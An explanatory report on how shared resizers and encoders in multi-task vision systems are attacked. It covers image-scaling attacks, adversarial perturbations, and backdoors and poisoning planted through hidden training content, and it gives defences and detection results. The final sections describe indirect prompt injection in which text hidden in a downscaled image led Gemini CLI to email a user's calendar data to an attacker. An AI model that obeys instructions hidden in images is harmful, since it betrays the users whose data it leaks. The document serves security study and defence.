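# Attacks on preprocessing stages and encoders shared by several AI tasks

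## How several vision tasks come to share their first stages

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as what a picture shows, where the objects in it are, and which pixels belong to the road. A system that performs several of these tasks on one image often does the early work only once. It decodes the file, resizes the picture, runs it through a large neural network, and passes the result to several smaller networks, one for each task. A *shared stage* is a processing step whose output more than one task uses. Sharing saves computation, but it also gives an attacker a single target, through which one altered image or malicious file can cause errors in all the later tasks or compromise them.

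Early multi-task systems joined several models, each built for one task. *Vision Generalist Model* (2025), a survey of such systems, reports that researchers later moved to one more capable model with a separate output part for each task. Carmakers have also adopted this design. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes Xiaomi-Drive-o1, a driving model that runs five tasks on one common network. One of those tasks, perception, itself covers objects, road geometry, segmentation and depth.

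### From one file to three answers

Suppose a phone stores a photograph of a street as a JPEG file, 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. A decoder unpacks the file into a grid of 12 million pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Most vision networks work on far smaller pictures, so the next step shrinks the photograph. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the machine-learning library PyTorch resizes the picture to 232 pixels along its shorter side and keeps the central square of 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. The program then normalises the picture by dividing every colour value by 255, subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed spread. A red value of 200 becomes 0.784 and then (0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 1.31.

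*Preprocessing* is everything done to the input before it reaches a learned model. In a vehicle, it starts before any file exists. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) traces the path from lens to application and describes an image signal processor that turns raw sensor readings into a colour picture and can also scale, crop and compress it for the vision models.

The *encoder* is the network that turns the preprocessed picture into *features*, the numbers that represent it. Engineers call the encoder a *backbone* when it is part of a larger trained network. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small square patches and compute a list of numbers for each patch, plus one list for the whole picture. The smallest version of DINOv2, a public encoder from Meta, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels and 384 numbers per patch. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore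 yields 256 patches and about 98,000 numbers.

A *head* is a small task-specific network that reads those features and produces an answer. Three kinds of head recur throughout this subject.

A classification head returns one label for the whole picture, usually with a confidence value, and is scored by accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A detection head returns boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence value, and is scored by *mean average precision* (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct; mAP averages it as the detector reports more and more boxes, then averages over object classes. A semantic segmentation head assigns a class to every pixel, which gives a mask for each class, and is scored by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). This is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover,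 averaged over classes. Detection uses the same ratio to decide whether a box fits well enough to count as correct. On the common benchmark COCO, mAP is also averaged over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three such heads on the successor to DINOv2. They reached 88.4 percent accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark, 65.6 mAP on COCO and 62.6 mIoU on ADE20k, a segmentation benchmark with 150 categories.

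The whole system fits in one line:

$$y_k = g_k(f(p(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the input file, $p$ the preprocessing, $f$ the encoder, $g_k$ the head for task $k$ and $y_k$ its output. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same notation without $p$.

If an attacker swaps $x$ for $x'$, preprocessing may yield a picture $p(x')$ that differs from $p(x)$. The encoder and the heads have no other source of information about the file, so every answer then depends on $p(x')$. Likewise, if the features change from $z$ to $z'$, every answer changes from $g_k(z)$ to $g_k(z')$. However, a fault inside $g_2$, such as a badly trained detection head, affects only $y_2$, because no other answer is computed with $g_2$.

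A change that reaches every head doesn't necessarily fool every head, since $g_k(z')$ may well equal $g_k(z)$ for some of them. An attacker who aims at one head can usually alter only the image, so the attack passes through $p$ and $f$ and also disturbs the input of the other heads. The formula alone doesn't determine whether those heads err too, so experiments have to measure it.

### Why engineers share stages

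Most of the computation happens in the encoder, or backbone. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports timings for a driving system that estimates depth, objects and occupied space from camera images. With a single frame, the shared backbone took 292.7 milliseconds, or 66.5 percent of the total, and the detection head took 28.5 milliseconds. With four frames, the backbone's share rose to 87.8 percent, while the heads took about as long as before. Running the backbone separately for each task would repeat the slowest step.

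This matters most for robots. *Visual Perception Engine* (Łucki, Becktor and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which one DINOv2 encoder feeds heads for depth, detection and segmentation on a small onboard computer. The example system has 27 million parameters, 69 percent fewer than three independent models would need. In a benchmark with eight tasks, one encoder with eight heads ran up to 2.3 times as fast as eight complete models.

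Scarce training data is another reason that tasks share an encoder. Meta trained DINOv3 on 1.7 billion images without human labels, and its announcement, *DINOv3* (2025), claims that a few annotated examples and a simple linear model are then enough for robust predictions at the level of single pixels. Siméoni and colleagues built a much larger detector, but they still trained only 100 million parameters and left the encoder's 6.7 billion unchanged. A farm-robotics project can hardly collect a billion images, so *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) keeps the public encoder frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change during training, and trains only a small adapter with a detection head and a segmentation head.

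Consistency is another reason to share preprocessing, which is easy to get wrong. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that no standard procedure exists, that the right one can vary even between two versions of the same model's weights, and that the wrong one can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. With a single preprocessing step for all tasks, there is only one to maintain, and a box and a mask refer to the same grid of pixels.

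Vision tasks don't have to share their first stages. Łucki and colleagues point to NVIDIA's robotics package Isaac ROS, which runs separate models for depth, detection and segmentation. They consider the repeated computation wasteful, but it may have some security benefit.

### Three kinds of fault

Shared stages fail in three ways that call for different defences, so it helps to keep them apart by name.

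In a *different-picture* fault, preprocessing delivers a different picture from the one a person sees on opening the file. An image-scaling attack does this by altering an image so that it shows something else after resizing. The encoder and the heads can then work perfectly and still describe the wrong scene. Their outputs will agree on a correct label, a well-placed box and a clean mask for an object that the person can't see in the original file, so comparing the outputs won't reveal the fault.

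In a *corrupted-features* fault, the image looks right to a person, but the encoder turns it into misleading numbers. An attacker may have changed the image very slightly to exploit the encoder's weaknesses, or tampered with the encoder itself to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input sets off.

A *code takeover* is an ordinary software break-in. Decoders are complicated programs that read files from strangers, and a flaw in one can let a crafted file run the attacker's instructions on the machine. The formula above then no longer limits the damage, because the attacker can choose what the decoder outputs and may also read data or reach programs unrelated to vision.

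In Łucki and colleagues' robot system, each head runs as a separate process, so if one head fails, the rest of the system continues. This design uses 214 megabytes of memory for each added task, compared with 48 when the heads run one after another in a single process. All the heads still read from the same buffer of features. If the encoder writes misleading features into it, separate processes don't protect the heads, because no process crashes.

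### Perturbations, budgets and access

Much of the evidence on corrupted features comes from experiments with *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an input, deliberately computed to make a model err. Pulfer and colleagues trained classification and segmentation heads on DINOv2 and found that the system handled common image processing well but adversarial perturbations badly.

The attacker picks a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from some goal, and changes the pixels step by step to improve it. A *perturbation budget* caps the total change; without one the attacker could simply paste in another picture. Pulfer and colleagues let no colour value move by more than 8 steps out of 255. They also held the attacked images to a fixed *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), a measure in decibels that rises as the change becomes less visible:

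$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and the altered image. At their setting of 40 decibels, it is about 6.5, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.5 steps out of 255, or one percent of the range. Few people would notice a change that small. Comparisons between attacks mean little unless the budgets match, because a larger budget makes almost any attack look strong.

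The type of attack depends on the loss. A *task-specific attack* uses the head and loss of one task, for instance to change the predicted label from "pedestrian" to something else. A *task-agnostic attack* uses no heads and moves the features as far as possible from their original values, to try to make every head fail.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. *White-box* access means full knowledge of the attacked model, which lets the attacker calculate exactly how each pixel influences the loss. *Black-box* access means seeing the model's outputs at most. An attacker without white-box access can still compute a perturbation on their own model and try it on the target. *Transfer* means that a perturbation succeeds against a model other than the one it was computed on. If a company keeps its heads secret but uses an encoder that is free to download, the attacker still has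 white-box access to the encoder $f$, which is all a task-agnostic attack requires.

### When one fault reaches every task

When one cause makes several components fail at once, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. Such failures matter most when one component is meant to check another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector and a segmentation model each miss one pedestrian in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both models miss the same pedestrian once in ten thousand cases. If all the errors come from a shared stage, both miss the same pedestrian once in a hundred cases, and the second model adds no safety because it catches none of the pedestrians the first one misses.

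For a single fault to reach all tasks in this way, they must use the same output of the shared stage, not just the same software. Ultralytics, whose YOLO models are widely used, lists its YOLO26 classifiers at 224 pixels and its detectors at 640. If one library resizes a photograph 4,480 pixels wide for both, the classifier's copy has one pixel for every 20 across the original's width, and the detector's copy has one for every 7. An image built to turn into something else when resized to 224 pixels may therefore not do so at 640.

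Two products may start from the same public encoder, but their features will differ if each team trains its own copy further. Cavagnero, Norouzi and colleagues (2026), in *PMT*, describe this as a practical drawback, because an encoder fine-tuned for one segmentation task can no longer serve any other. EoMT, a fast segmentation design, depends on such fine-tuning. With a frozen DINOv3 encoder, it scored 6.8 out of 100 on panoptic quality, which measures segmentation including the separation of individual objects, while a slower conventional design scored 56.4. *PMT* moves the task-specific work into a separate decoder, so that the encoder can stay frozen and be shared. Efficiency research is therefore working to bring back shared encoders, where one fault reaches every task.

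Tasks that run separate copies of a stage can still share a weakness if the copies have a common origin. A perturbation computed on the public encoder may transfer to the retrained copies, and a flaw in a decoding library exists in every program that includes the library. The attacker, however, has to find out whether the perturbation transfers, or get a malicious file to each program separately.

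Published claims that several tasks share one pass through an encoder therefore need checking. Siméoni and colleagues write that one pass through DINOv3 can serve several tasks, and its design allows this. But the scores they report come from inputs of different sizes (512 pixels for classification, 896 for segmentation and 2,048 for detection), which require three separate passes. In Łucki and colleagues' robot, the heads do all use features from one pass over one frame.

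## Image resizing: the scaling attack and why it works

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, were the first to describe an image-scaling attack, which makes resizing produce a different picture from the one a person sees. One of their images, 672 by 224 pixels, showed sheep. When Caffe, an early deep-learning framework, shrank it to the 224 by 224 pixels that its classifier required, it became a picture of a wolf. The classifier correctly labeled the resized picture "white wolf".

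The attack is easiest to see with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one source pixel for each output pixel and discards the rest. To shrink a 4-by-4 pixel grid to 2 by 2, it copies four pixels and discards twelve. An attacker can write the hidden picture into the four copied pixels and leave the other twelve unchanged. In a large photograph, the altered pixels look like faint, regular noise.

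### How an attacker builds the image

The attacker starts with a source image $S$, which people should see, and a smaller target image $T$, which the model should receive. The attack image is $S + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change to each pixel. It has to look like $S$ at full size and match $T$ after resizing. Enlarging $T$ would meet only the second requirement, and leaving $S$ unchanged would meet only the first, so the difficulty is meeting both with one image.

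The 2017 preprint had only a few example images. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the search with a program that finds the smallest change that still produces the target:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\,\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\,\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attack minimises the sum of all squared pixel changes while keeping every pixel of the resized image within $\varepsilon$ of the target and every value of $S + \Delta$ between 0 and 255. In their tests, Xiao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to one percent of that range, or about 2.5 steps.

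This problem is much easier than it looks, because common resizing functions only compute weighted averages of pixels. Two fixed tables of weights describe the whole operation:

$$\text{scale}(S+\Delta) = L\,(S+\Delta)\,R$$

If $S$ is 896 by 896 and $T$ is 224 by 224, then $L$ is a 224 by 896 matrix that combines rows, and $R$ is an 896 by 224 matrix that combines columns. Each row of $L$ contains the weights for one row of the output, and these weights add up to one. The condition is linear in $\Delta$ and the objective is quadratic, so standard software can solve the problem reliably.

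Solving for all 802,816 pixels of a colour channel at once would still be slow. Libraries usually shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, so the attack reverses these steps one at a time, starting with the vertical one. It takes a horizontally shrunken copy of $S$, with 896 rows and 224 columns, and changes each column so that vertical shrinking turns it into the matching column of $T$. It then changes each row of the full-size $S$ so that horizontal shrinking turns it into the matching row of this intermediate picture. In this example, the attack solves 1,120 small problems with 896 unknowns each.

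The calculation doesn't involve the classifier, so the attacker needs to know only the resizing algorithm and the output size, which determine $L$ and $R$. If the code is closed but the attacker can run it, they can find the weights by resizing a test image. Xiao and colleagues used a picture that was black except for a diagonal of white pixels, and the brightness of each output pixel showed how strongly each source pixel contributed.

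### Why so few pixels decide the result

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) found that an invisible $\Delta$ often exists because many resizers sample the source too sparsely. If every source pixel affected the resized image equally, the attacker would need to repaint the whole source.

A resizing algorithm places a small window of weights, the *kernel*, over the source and computes one output pixel from the source pixels inside it. Then it moves the window and repeats the calculation. The *kernel width* σ is the number of neighbouring source pixels in the window along one direction. The distance between one position of the window and the next is the *scaling ratio* β, the source size divided by the target size. When β is larger than σ, the windows leave gaps, and pixels in the gaps have no influence on the result. Quiring and colleagues derived an upper bound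 on the share $r$ of pixels that count, with $h$ for the horizontal and $v$ for the vertical direction:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

Shrinking an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 gives a scaling ratio β of 4 in both directions. With a kernel width σ of 1, at most 1/16 of the source pixels (50,176 out of 802,816) affect the output. With a width of 2, at most a quarter do. *Area averaging* sets σ equal to β and weights every pixel in the window equally, so all the source pixels affect the output. An attacker can't normally change σ but can often choose the size of the source image. If σ is fixed, doubling the image's width and height cuts the share of pixels that affect the output to a quarter of its previous value.

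Suppose an attacker targets a row of eight light grey pixels, each with the value 200, that will be shrunk to two. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each group of four, so changing just those two pixels to 20, almost black, makes the output 20 and 20. Area averaging turns the same altered row into 155 and 155, because each group contains three pixels of 200 and one of 20. An average of 20 requires the four values in a group to add up to 80. One untouched pixel of 200 exceeds that sum, so the attacker has to darken all eight pixels, which makes the change easy to see.

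What goes wrong in the sparse case is known in signal processing as *aliasing*, the appearance of false patterns when samples are too far apart to capture the detail in a signal. Ordinary aliasing is accidental, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Quiring and colleagues describe the scaling attack as targeted aliasing, in which the attacker adds fine detail at exactly the spacing of the samples to choose which false pattern appears.

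Sparse sampling also explains why a large change can be hard to see. Suppose the hidden picture differs from the source by 100 steps at a typical pixel. At β = 4 and a kernel width of 1, only every sixteenth pixel changes, so the mean squared change is 10,000 / 16 = 625 and the PSNR is about 20 decibels. At β = 8 it is about 26 decibels. Both figures are far below the 40 decibels that Pulfer and colleagues allowed for adversarial perturbations, so a scaling attack doesn't meet a strict perturbation budget. It makes big changes to isolated pixels and relies on the eye to blend those pixels with their neighbours.

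The bound is only a rough guide to safety, because it includes pixels that have almost no weight. A bicubic kernel is four pixels wide, so at β = 4 the kernels cover the whole image, but the pixels near each kernel's edge contribute little. Some image sizes are also less safe than the kernel width suggests. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that resizing with OpenCV or TensorFlow is effectively nearest-neighbour when β is an odd whole number. The sheep image of 2017 was exactly three times as wide as its target, so one pixel in three determined the result, even though Caffe used bilinear resizing by default.

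### Which libraries were vulnerable

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries that most deep-learning programs used for resizing, and found these kernel widths:

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area averaging | β | β | β |

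Most kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow have a fixed width, so a large enough source image always has pixels that don't affect the output. Pillow widens its kernel in proportion to the shrinking, except in nearest-neighbour mode. Its windows also overlap. When Pillow's bilinear mode shrinks four pixels to two, the first output pixel is 3/7 of the first source pixel, 3/7 of the second and 1/7 of the third, and the second output pixel is 1/7 of the second source pixel and 3/7 each of the third and fourth. An attacker who changes the second source pixel to control one output pixel also changes the other and has to compensate elsewhere.

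To test the analysis, the researchers attacked a pretrained VGG19, a standard image classifier with an input of 224 by 224 pixels. They drew 600 source images from ImageNet, 120 for each of five bands of scaling ratios between 2 and 10, and paired each with a random target image of a different class. They counted an attack as successful if the resized image and the target shared at least one of their five most likely labels. The attack succeeded against the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic modes of all three libraries. Only Pillow's bilinear mode lowered the success rate somewhat, to 87 percent.

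Thirty-six participants looked at full-size attack images and chose which of three classes they could see: the source, the hidden target or something unrelated. The attack counted as a success only if a participant chose the source alone. Participants missed most of the hidden images at scaling ratios above 5 with OpenCV and TensorFlow, but they always noticed them with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic modes.

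This study showed that bicubic resizing with a fixed kernel also fails at high scaling ratios, although the 2017 preprint had suggested bicubic resizing as a more robust choice. It also corrected the impression left by the 2019 paper, which reported success against nearly all the default algorithms of the major frameworks. That paper counted an attack as successful if the solver met its constraints and the image fooled the classifier, regardless of whether viewers would notice the manipulation. In PyTorch, which loaded images through Pillow and used bilinear resizing by default, the same attack would have been plainly visible.

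These widths apply to the versions in the table. Libraries change their defaults, and some let the programmer switch smoothing on or off, so an engineer can't tell from an algorithm's name whether it is safe. For example, "bilinear" meant a width of 2 in one library and 2β in another. The engineer can instead measure the weights of the installed version with the diagonal test image. If many source pixels have a weight of zero, the resizer is vulnerable at that ratio.

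### Attacks on services with hidden settings

Companies that offer image recognition over the internet don't publish how they resize uploads. Xiao and colleagues found that an attacker can work it out, because there are few plausible settings. They considered 100 output sizes, from 201 to 300 pixels, with two libraries and three algorithms, which makes 600 combinations. Each probing image contained four small hidden pictures, of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, and each picture appeared only when the image was resized with one particular combination. If the service labeled the image "zebra", the attacker knew which combination it used. The whole search took 150 queries and a few minutes.

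The researchers used this method on services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent returned "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident answer for every image. Azure tagged more than 60 percent of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. These figures describe the services in 2019. All four companies acknowledged the report, and three said they were working on a fix.

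The attack has practical limits even against a vulnerable resizer. If a program crops, blurs or rotates an image before shrinking it, that step shifts or mixes the pixels the attacker prepared, so the attacker has to find out about it and compensate. Some colour combinations also make the attack visible. For example, a black target inside a white source leaves dark dots. The attacker must also control the exact pixel values of a file, which is simple with an upload but much harder for someone who controls only the scene in front of a camera, even though cameras also scale their pictures.

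### Resizers and filters that stop hidden pictures

The simplest defence is to accept only images that are already the right size, which works for a factory camera but not for a website. Among resizing methods, area averaging and Pillow's wide kernels gave the best protection. Quiring and colleagues then tried to defeat both with attacks designed for them.

In the attack on Pillow, the solver could change two pixels freely and the others by at most 10 steps, a limit meant to keep the hidden picture out of sight. The attack failed on all 120 image pairs with bilinear resizing and on all but one with bicubic resizing, and the one success left obvious traces. Against area averaging, one variant made small changes to every pixel and another made large changes to as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target label and ruined the source image. The mean PSNR was 8.6 decibels for the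 small changes and 6.7 for the large ones, where anything under 15 counted as a failure. Choosing source images that already resembled the target raised the averages to 16 and 12 decibels, but the target stayed visible.

These experiments can't rule out a cleverer attack, but the way area averaging works supports their results. It shrinks a picture by replacing each small block of pixels with the block's average colour, which is roughly what a person sees from a few steps back. An attacker therefore can't change those averages much without changing what the person sees.

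Safe resizing has drawbacks. Area averaging must read every pixel, and its uniform weights blur fine detail. It also dilutes the attacker's pixels without removing them, as the value of 155 in the example shows. This residue sometimes caused the classifier to output a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted.

For systems that must keep a vulnerable resizer, the researchers proposed a filter that repairs the image before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizer will sample and replaces each with the median of the pixels around it, excluding any other sampled pixels. The window for this median is twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio. In the row of eight pixels, the neighbours are all 200, so the filter restores the two darkened pixels to exactly 200. An attacker would have to alter about half the pixels in a window to control its median.

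The median filter recovered the original label for at least 99.6 percent of attack images and left the label of at least 98.9 percent of normal images unchanged. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, recovered between 88 and 98 percent. Both took much less time than one pass through VGG19. Attackers who knew about the median filter couldn't force their label until they were allowed to rewrite about 40 percent of each window, and the manipulation was already clearly visible at 20 percent.

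All this supports the view in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) that protection is trivial to apply once the defender knows about the threat. Few attacks on machine learning are this simple to fix, and this one is because a resizer is a short, known formula. If several tasks share one resizer, replacing it protects them all. However, the replacement also blurs the input to every task, and the published accuracy losses are for a classifier. A detector for distant pedestrians or a segmentation head for thin poles could lose more.

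### Perturbations hidden by the resizer

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, also used sparse sampling to hide an adversarial perturbation. Suppose an image shrinks from 672 by 672 to 224 by 224 pixels with a kernel width of 1. The perturbation then has to occupy only one in nine pixels of the large image. Its mean squared size there is a ninth of its mean squared size in the image the model receives, which raises the PSNR by about 9.5 decibels.

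Gao and colleagues studied an attacker who has black-box access and sees only the final label. Attacks of this kind add random noise to an image, record which noisy versions change the label, and use the results to estimate how to alter the image next. Most random noise added to a large image has no effect, because it falls on pixels that the resizer discards. Gao and colleagues instead generated the noise at the model's input size and projected it back onto the large image, so that it changed the pixels the resizer uses. They added this step to two existing attacks. With the same number of queries, the improved attacks needed smaller perturbations, and the method also worked on a commercial image-analysis service.

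The attack by Gao and colleagues remained effective against four of the five defences they tested, including the median filter. That filter is a strong defence because it ignores outliers. If an attacker raises the middle one of the values 1, 2 and 3, the median stops rising at 3, however large the change. An ordinary search then stalls, because it keeps enlarging the perturbation to no effect. They instead guided the search with a smoother function, a weighted average that leaves out the extreme values, and found changes that do move the median. A perturbation needs to move it only slightly, whereas replacing a sheep with a wolf takes a large shift at nearly every sampled pixel.

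A filter against hidden pictures therefore doesn't stop every attack that passes through the resizer. The five defences did not include area averaging, which would remove the attacker's advantage in this example because it samples every pixel equally. The model itself would still be vulnerable to perturbations.

### Detecting an attack

Safe resizing stops an attack without revealing that someone tried it. A company that wants to find attack images in a training collection, or the person who uploaded them, needs a detector. Early methods shrank an image, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. Xiao and colleagues compared histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. In their example, the similarity was 0.96 for a normal image and 0.50 for an attack image. *Decamouflage* (2020) added more comparisons and a test in the *frequency spectrum*, which describes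 an image as a sum of waves.

The spectrum can reveal the attack because the altered pixels are evenly spaced. When 896 pixels shrink to 224, the attacker changes every fourth pixel. This pattern repeats 224 times across the image and causes peaks in the spectrum at multiples of 224. The test in *Decamouflage* looked for extra peaks anywhere, but normal photographs have those too. When Quiring and colleagues retested it in 2023, its accuracy was 50 percent, no better than chance.

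Their own tests check only the places where an attack must leave peaks. For each vulnerable resizer, they used 585 attack images and 585 normal ones, and set the threshold to give one percent false alarms. When the attack replaced the whole picture, measuring the distance between expected and actual peaks was 100 percent accurate. Repairing the sampled pixels with the median filter and measuring how much the image changed was 99.8 percent accurate.

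Local changes were harder to detect. The researchers hid a 225-pixel black box in a resized image of 50,176 pixels, and the best method reached about 90 percent. The older methods did little better than chance because most of the image was unchanged.

An attacker who knows about the frequency tests can defeat them. By adding false peaks to the spectrum, the researchers reduced the accuracy of the peak-distance test from 100 to 62 percent for whole-image attacks, while 99 percent of the images still produced the attacker's label. They recommend combining frequency tests with methods that compare pixels, which they expect to resist such tricks. The study didn't test an attack on the comparison of shrunken and enlarged copies, so for that method the expectation rests on an analysis of how enlarging works. The figures also don't cover hidden perturbations, an attack that Quiring and colleagues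 excluded and that Gao and colleagues had already used to get past three detectors.

### Hidden content in training data

Image-scaling attacks can also corrupt a model through its training data. People who build a training set often check images and labels by eye at full size, but the model trains on smaller copies. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) studied what an insider could get past such a check. They enlarged the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, to 256 by 256 pixels so that shrinking them to 32 by 32 would allow an attack.

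In one experiment, a backdoor was planted by adding a black square to the corner of some training images and labeling those images as a chosen class. With five percent of the training data altered, the network assigned nearly every image with the square to that class. Hiding the square with a scaling attack didn't reduce the success rate, but the images still had the wrong labels, so a careful reviewer could notice, for example, a dog labeled as a cat.

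Another experiment removed that clue. The attacker wants the model to mistake one particular picture of a dog for a cat, so they blend that picture into many cat pictures at 30 percent strength. The labels stay correct, and the scaling attack makes the faint dog invisible at full size. The poisoning worked almost as well as it did without concealment. The histogram test caught 94.5 percent of these images with a false alarm rate of one percent, until Quiring and Rieck adjusted the brightness of the hidden content to match the source. The frequency tests of 2023 do much better, with an accuracy above 99 percent on images with such faint overlays, as long as the attacker doesn't adapt to them.

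An attacker can also hide written instructions for an AI assistant in a picture if the assistant shrinks uploads, because a person checks the full-size picture while the model receives the smaller one.

### From one classifier to several tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers that label a whole picture, including GoogleNet, VGG19, the small CIFAR-10 network and the Chinese cloud services. One later demonstration extended the attack to YOLOv3, an object detector. The closest result to a multi-task attack came when Xiao and colleagues sent Azure an image with a hidden wolf. Azure returned the caption "a close up of a wolf" and, separately, the tag "wolf" with a confidence of 0.98. Both outputs were wrong, but the researchers couldn't see whether they came from the same resized copy. None of these studies ran classification, detection and segmentation heads on the same attack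 image and counted how many failed.

If a system resizes an image once for all its heads, there is a strong argument that a scaling attack would make them all fail. When the target is a photograph of a wolf and the resized image matches it to within one percent of the pixel value range, the heads receive practically an ordinary wolf photograph, and good models will treat it as one.

The argument is weaker when the downscaled image matches the target poorly. Quiring and colleagues started with a tolerance of one step out of 255 and raised it to as much as 50 when the solver found no solution. Errors of that size in a few rows or columns can leave a label unchanged but may alter the exact edge of a mask.

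Attacks on object detection and segmentation can also change less of the image. An attacker who wants to change the label of a street scene probably has to replace most of it with the hidden picture, but replacing one pedestrian with empty road may be enough to make a detector miss that pedestrian. Methods for detecting scaling attacks catch such local changes less reliably. The experiments with local changes used backdoor triggers, not missing objects, so the detection rate for this case is unknown.

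Resizing the image separately for each task makes the attack harder but does not necessarily prevent it. Suppose the photograph in the earlier example, which is 4,480 pixels wide and is resized to 224 pixels for a classifier and 640 for a detector, is square and both programs use nearest-neighbour resizing. The classifier's copy then uses one pixel in 400 and the detector's copy one in 49, and the two grids share one position in 140 along each direction. An attacker who knows both sizes could in principle write a hidden picture into each grid by changing about 2.3 percent of the pixels in total. The probing images of 2019 held four pictures for four different settings, each in its own part of the image. With wider kernels the grids would overlap more, and with area averaging in both programs neither picture would stay hidden.

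## AI assistants that shrink uploaded images

In most of the experiments described so far, scaling attacks produced a wrong label. Against AI assistants such as Google's Gemini, they may also trigger actions. These assistants run on *vision-language models*, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, and many can use outside tools, for instance to look up a calendar or send an email. If a written instruction appears in a photograph when the assistant shrinks it, the model may carry out the instruction.

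This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. It works because the model cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from text in a file. The attack is *indirect* when the attacker never contacts the model but plants the instructions in an image, document or web page that reaches it later.

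An attacker can inject a prompt through an image without relying on resizing. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), researchers took a picture of a tiger, wrote on it that the model should not describe the image, and then asked what the image showed. LLaVA-72B, the best open-source model in the test, obeyed the text. The study attributes this to the ability to follow instructions, which improves with model size, so better models can be easier to mislead this way. But users can read plain text on a picture, and resizing gives the attacker a way to hide it.

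### Hidden text in Google's products

In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security research and consulting firm Trail of Bits, described images whose hidden text became readable only after an AI assistant had shrunk them. The firm made the attack work on the AI assistant Genspark and on five Google products: Gemini CLI (a command-line tool for developers), Vertex AI Studio (another developer tool), Gemini's website, Gemini's programming interface, and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The firm wrote that the problem extends far beyond these systems, but it named no others and gave no success rates.

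The cause is the aliasing described in the previous section. Older vision models accepted only one image size. Newer ones often accept more, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. As with the cloud services of 2019, the researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method. They used test patterns to do this.

The most serious demonstration combined Gemini CLI with Zapier, a service that lets an assistant act in other applications. A user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless. The model read hidden text in the shrunken copy, used Zapier to fetch data from the user's Google Calendar, and emailed the data to the attacker.

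Gemini CLI displayed no preview, so the user couldn't see the text. It also didn't ask before sending the data, because the researchers had used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which turns on a setting called "trust". This setting approves every *tool call*, or request by the model to use an outside tool. Without it, the image could still have misled the model, but the user could have refused the tool call.

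Vertex AI Studio displays the picture at full size. That may be worse than no preview, because a careful user who checks it sees a different picture from the one the model receives. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that victims are even less likely to discover the attack when they use a command-line program.

### Google's safeguards

Google's own default is safer than the setting in the Zapier configuration. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, "trust" is off unless someone turns it on, and the program asks for confirmation before it uses an outside tool. The user can approve one call, always allow that tool, always allow every tool from that server, or cancel. However, a user who always allows every tool from a server is as exposed as the user in the demonstration, and one of the documentation's sample configurations turns "trust"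 on.

The program also restricts tools in folders the user hasn't marked as trusted. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* explains that in these folders the program always asks before running a tool and doesn't connect to outside tool servers. The calendar demonstration would have failed in an untrusted folder because the model couldn't have reached Zapier. But people usually trust the folder that holds their own project, and a malicious image can end up there.

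Google has also described its wider approach to prompt injection, though not in reply to Trail of Bits. Google (2025) said in June that when its defences stop an injection, users see a notice with a link to more information. The notice helps only if the defences detect the injection. After Google fixed a different flaw in Gemini CLI in July, SC Media quoted the company as saying that the program's security model centres on sandboxing, or running a program in a closed-off environment. Tracebit, which had found the flaw, pointed out that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. A sandbox mainly protects the computer it runs on, and may not stop a model from misusing an online service that the user has connected.

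### One resizer for every request

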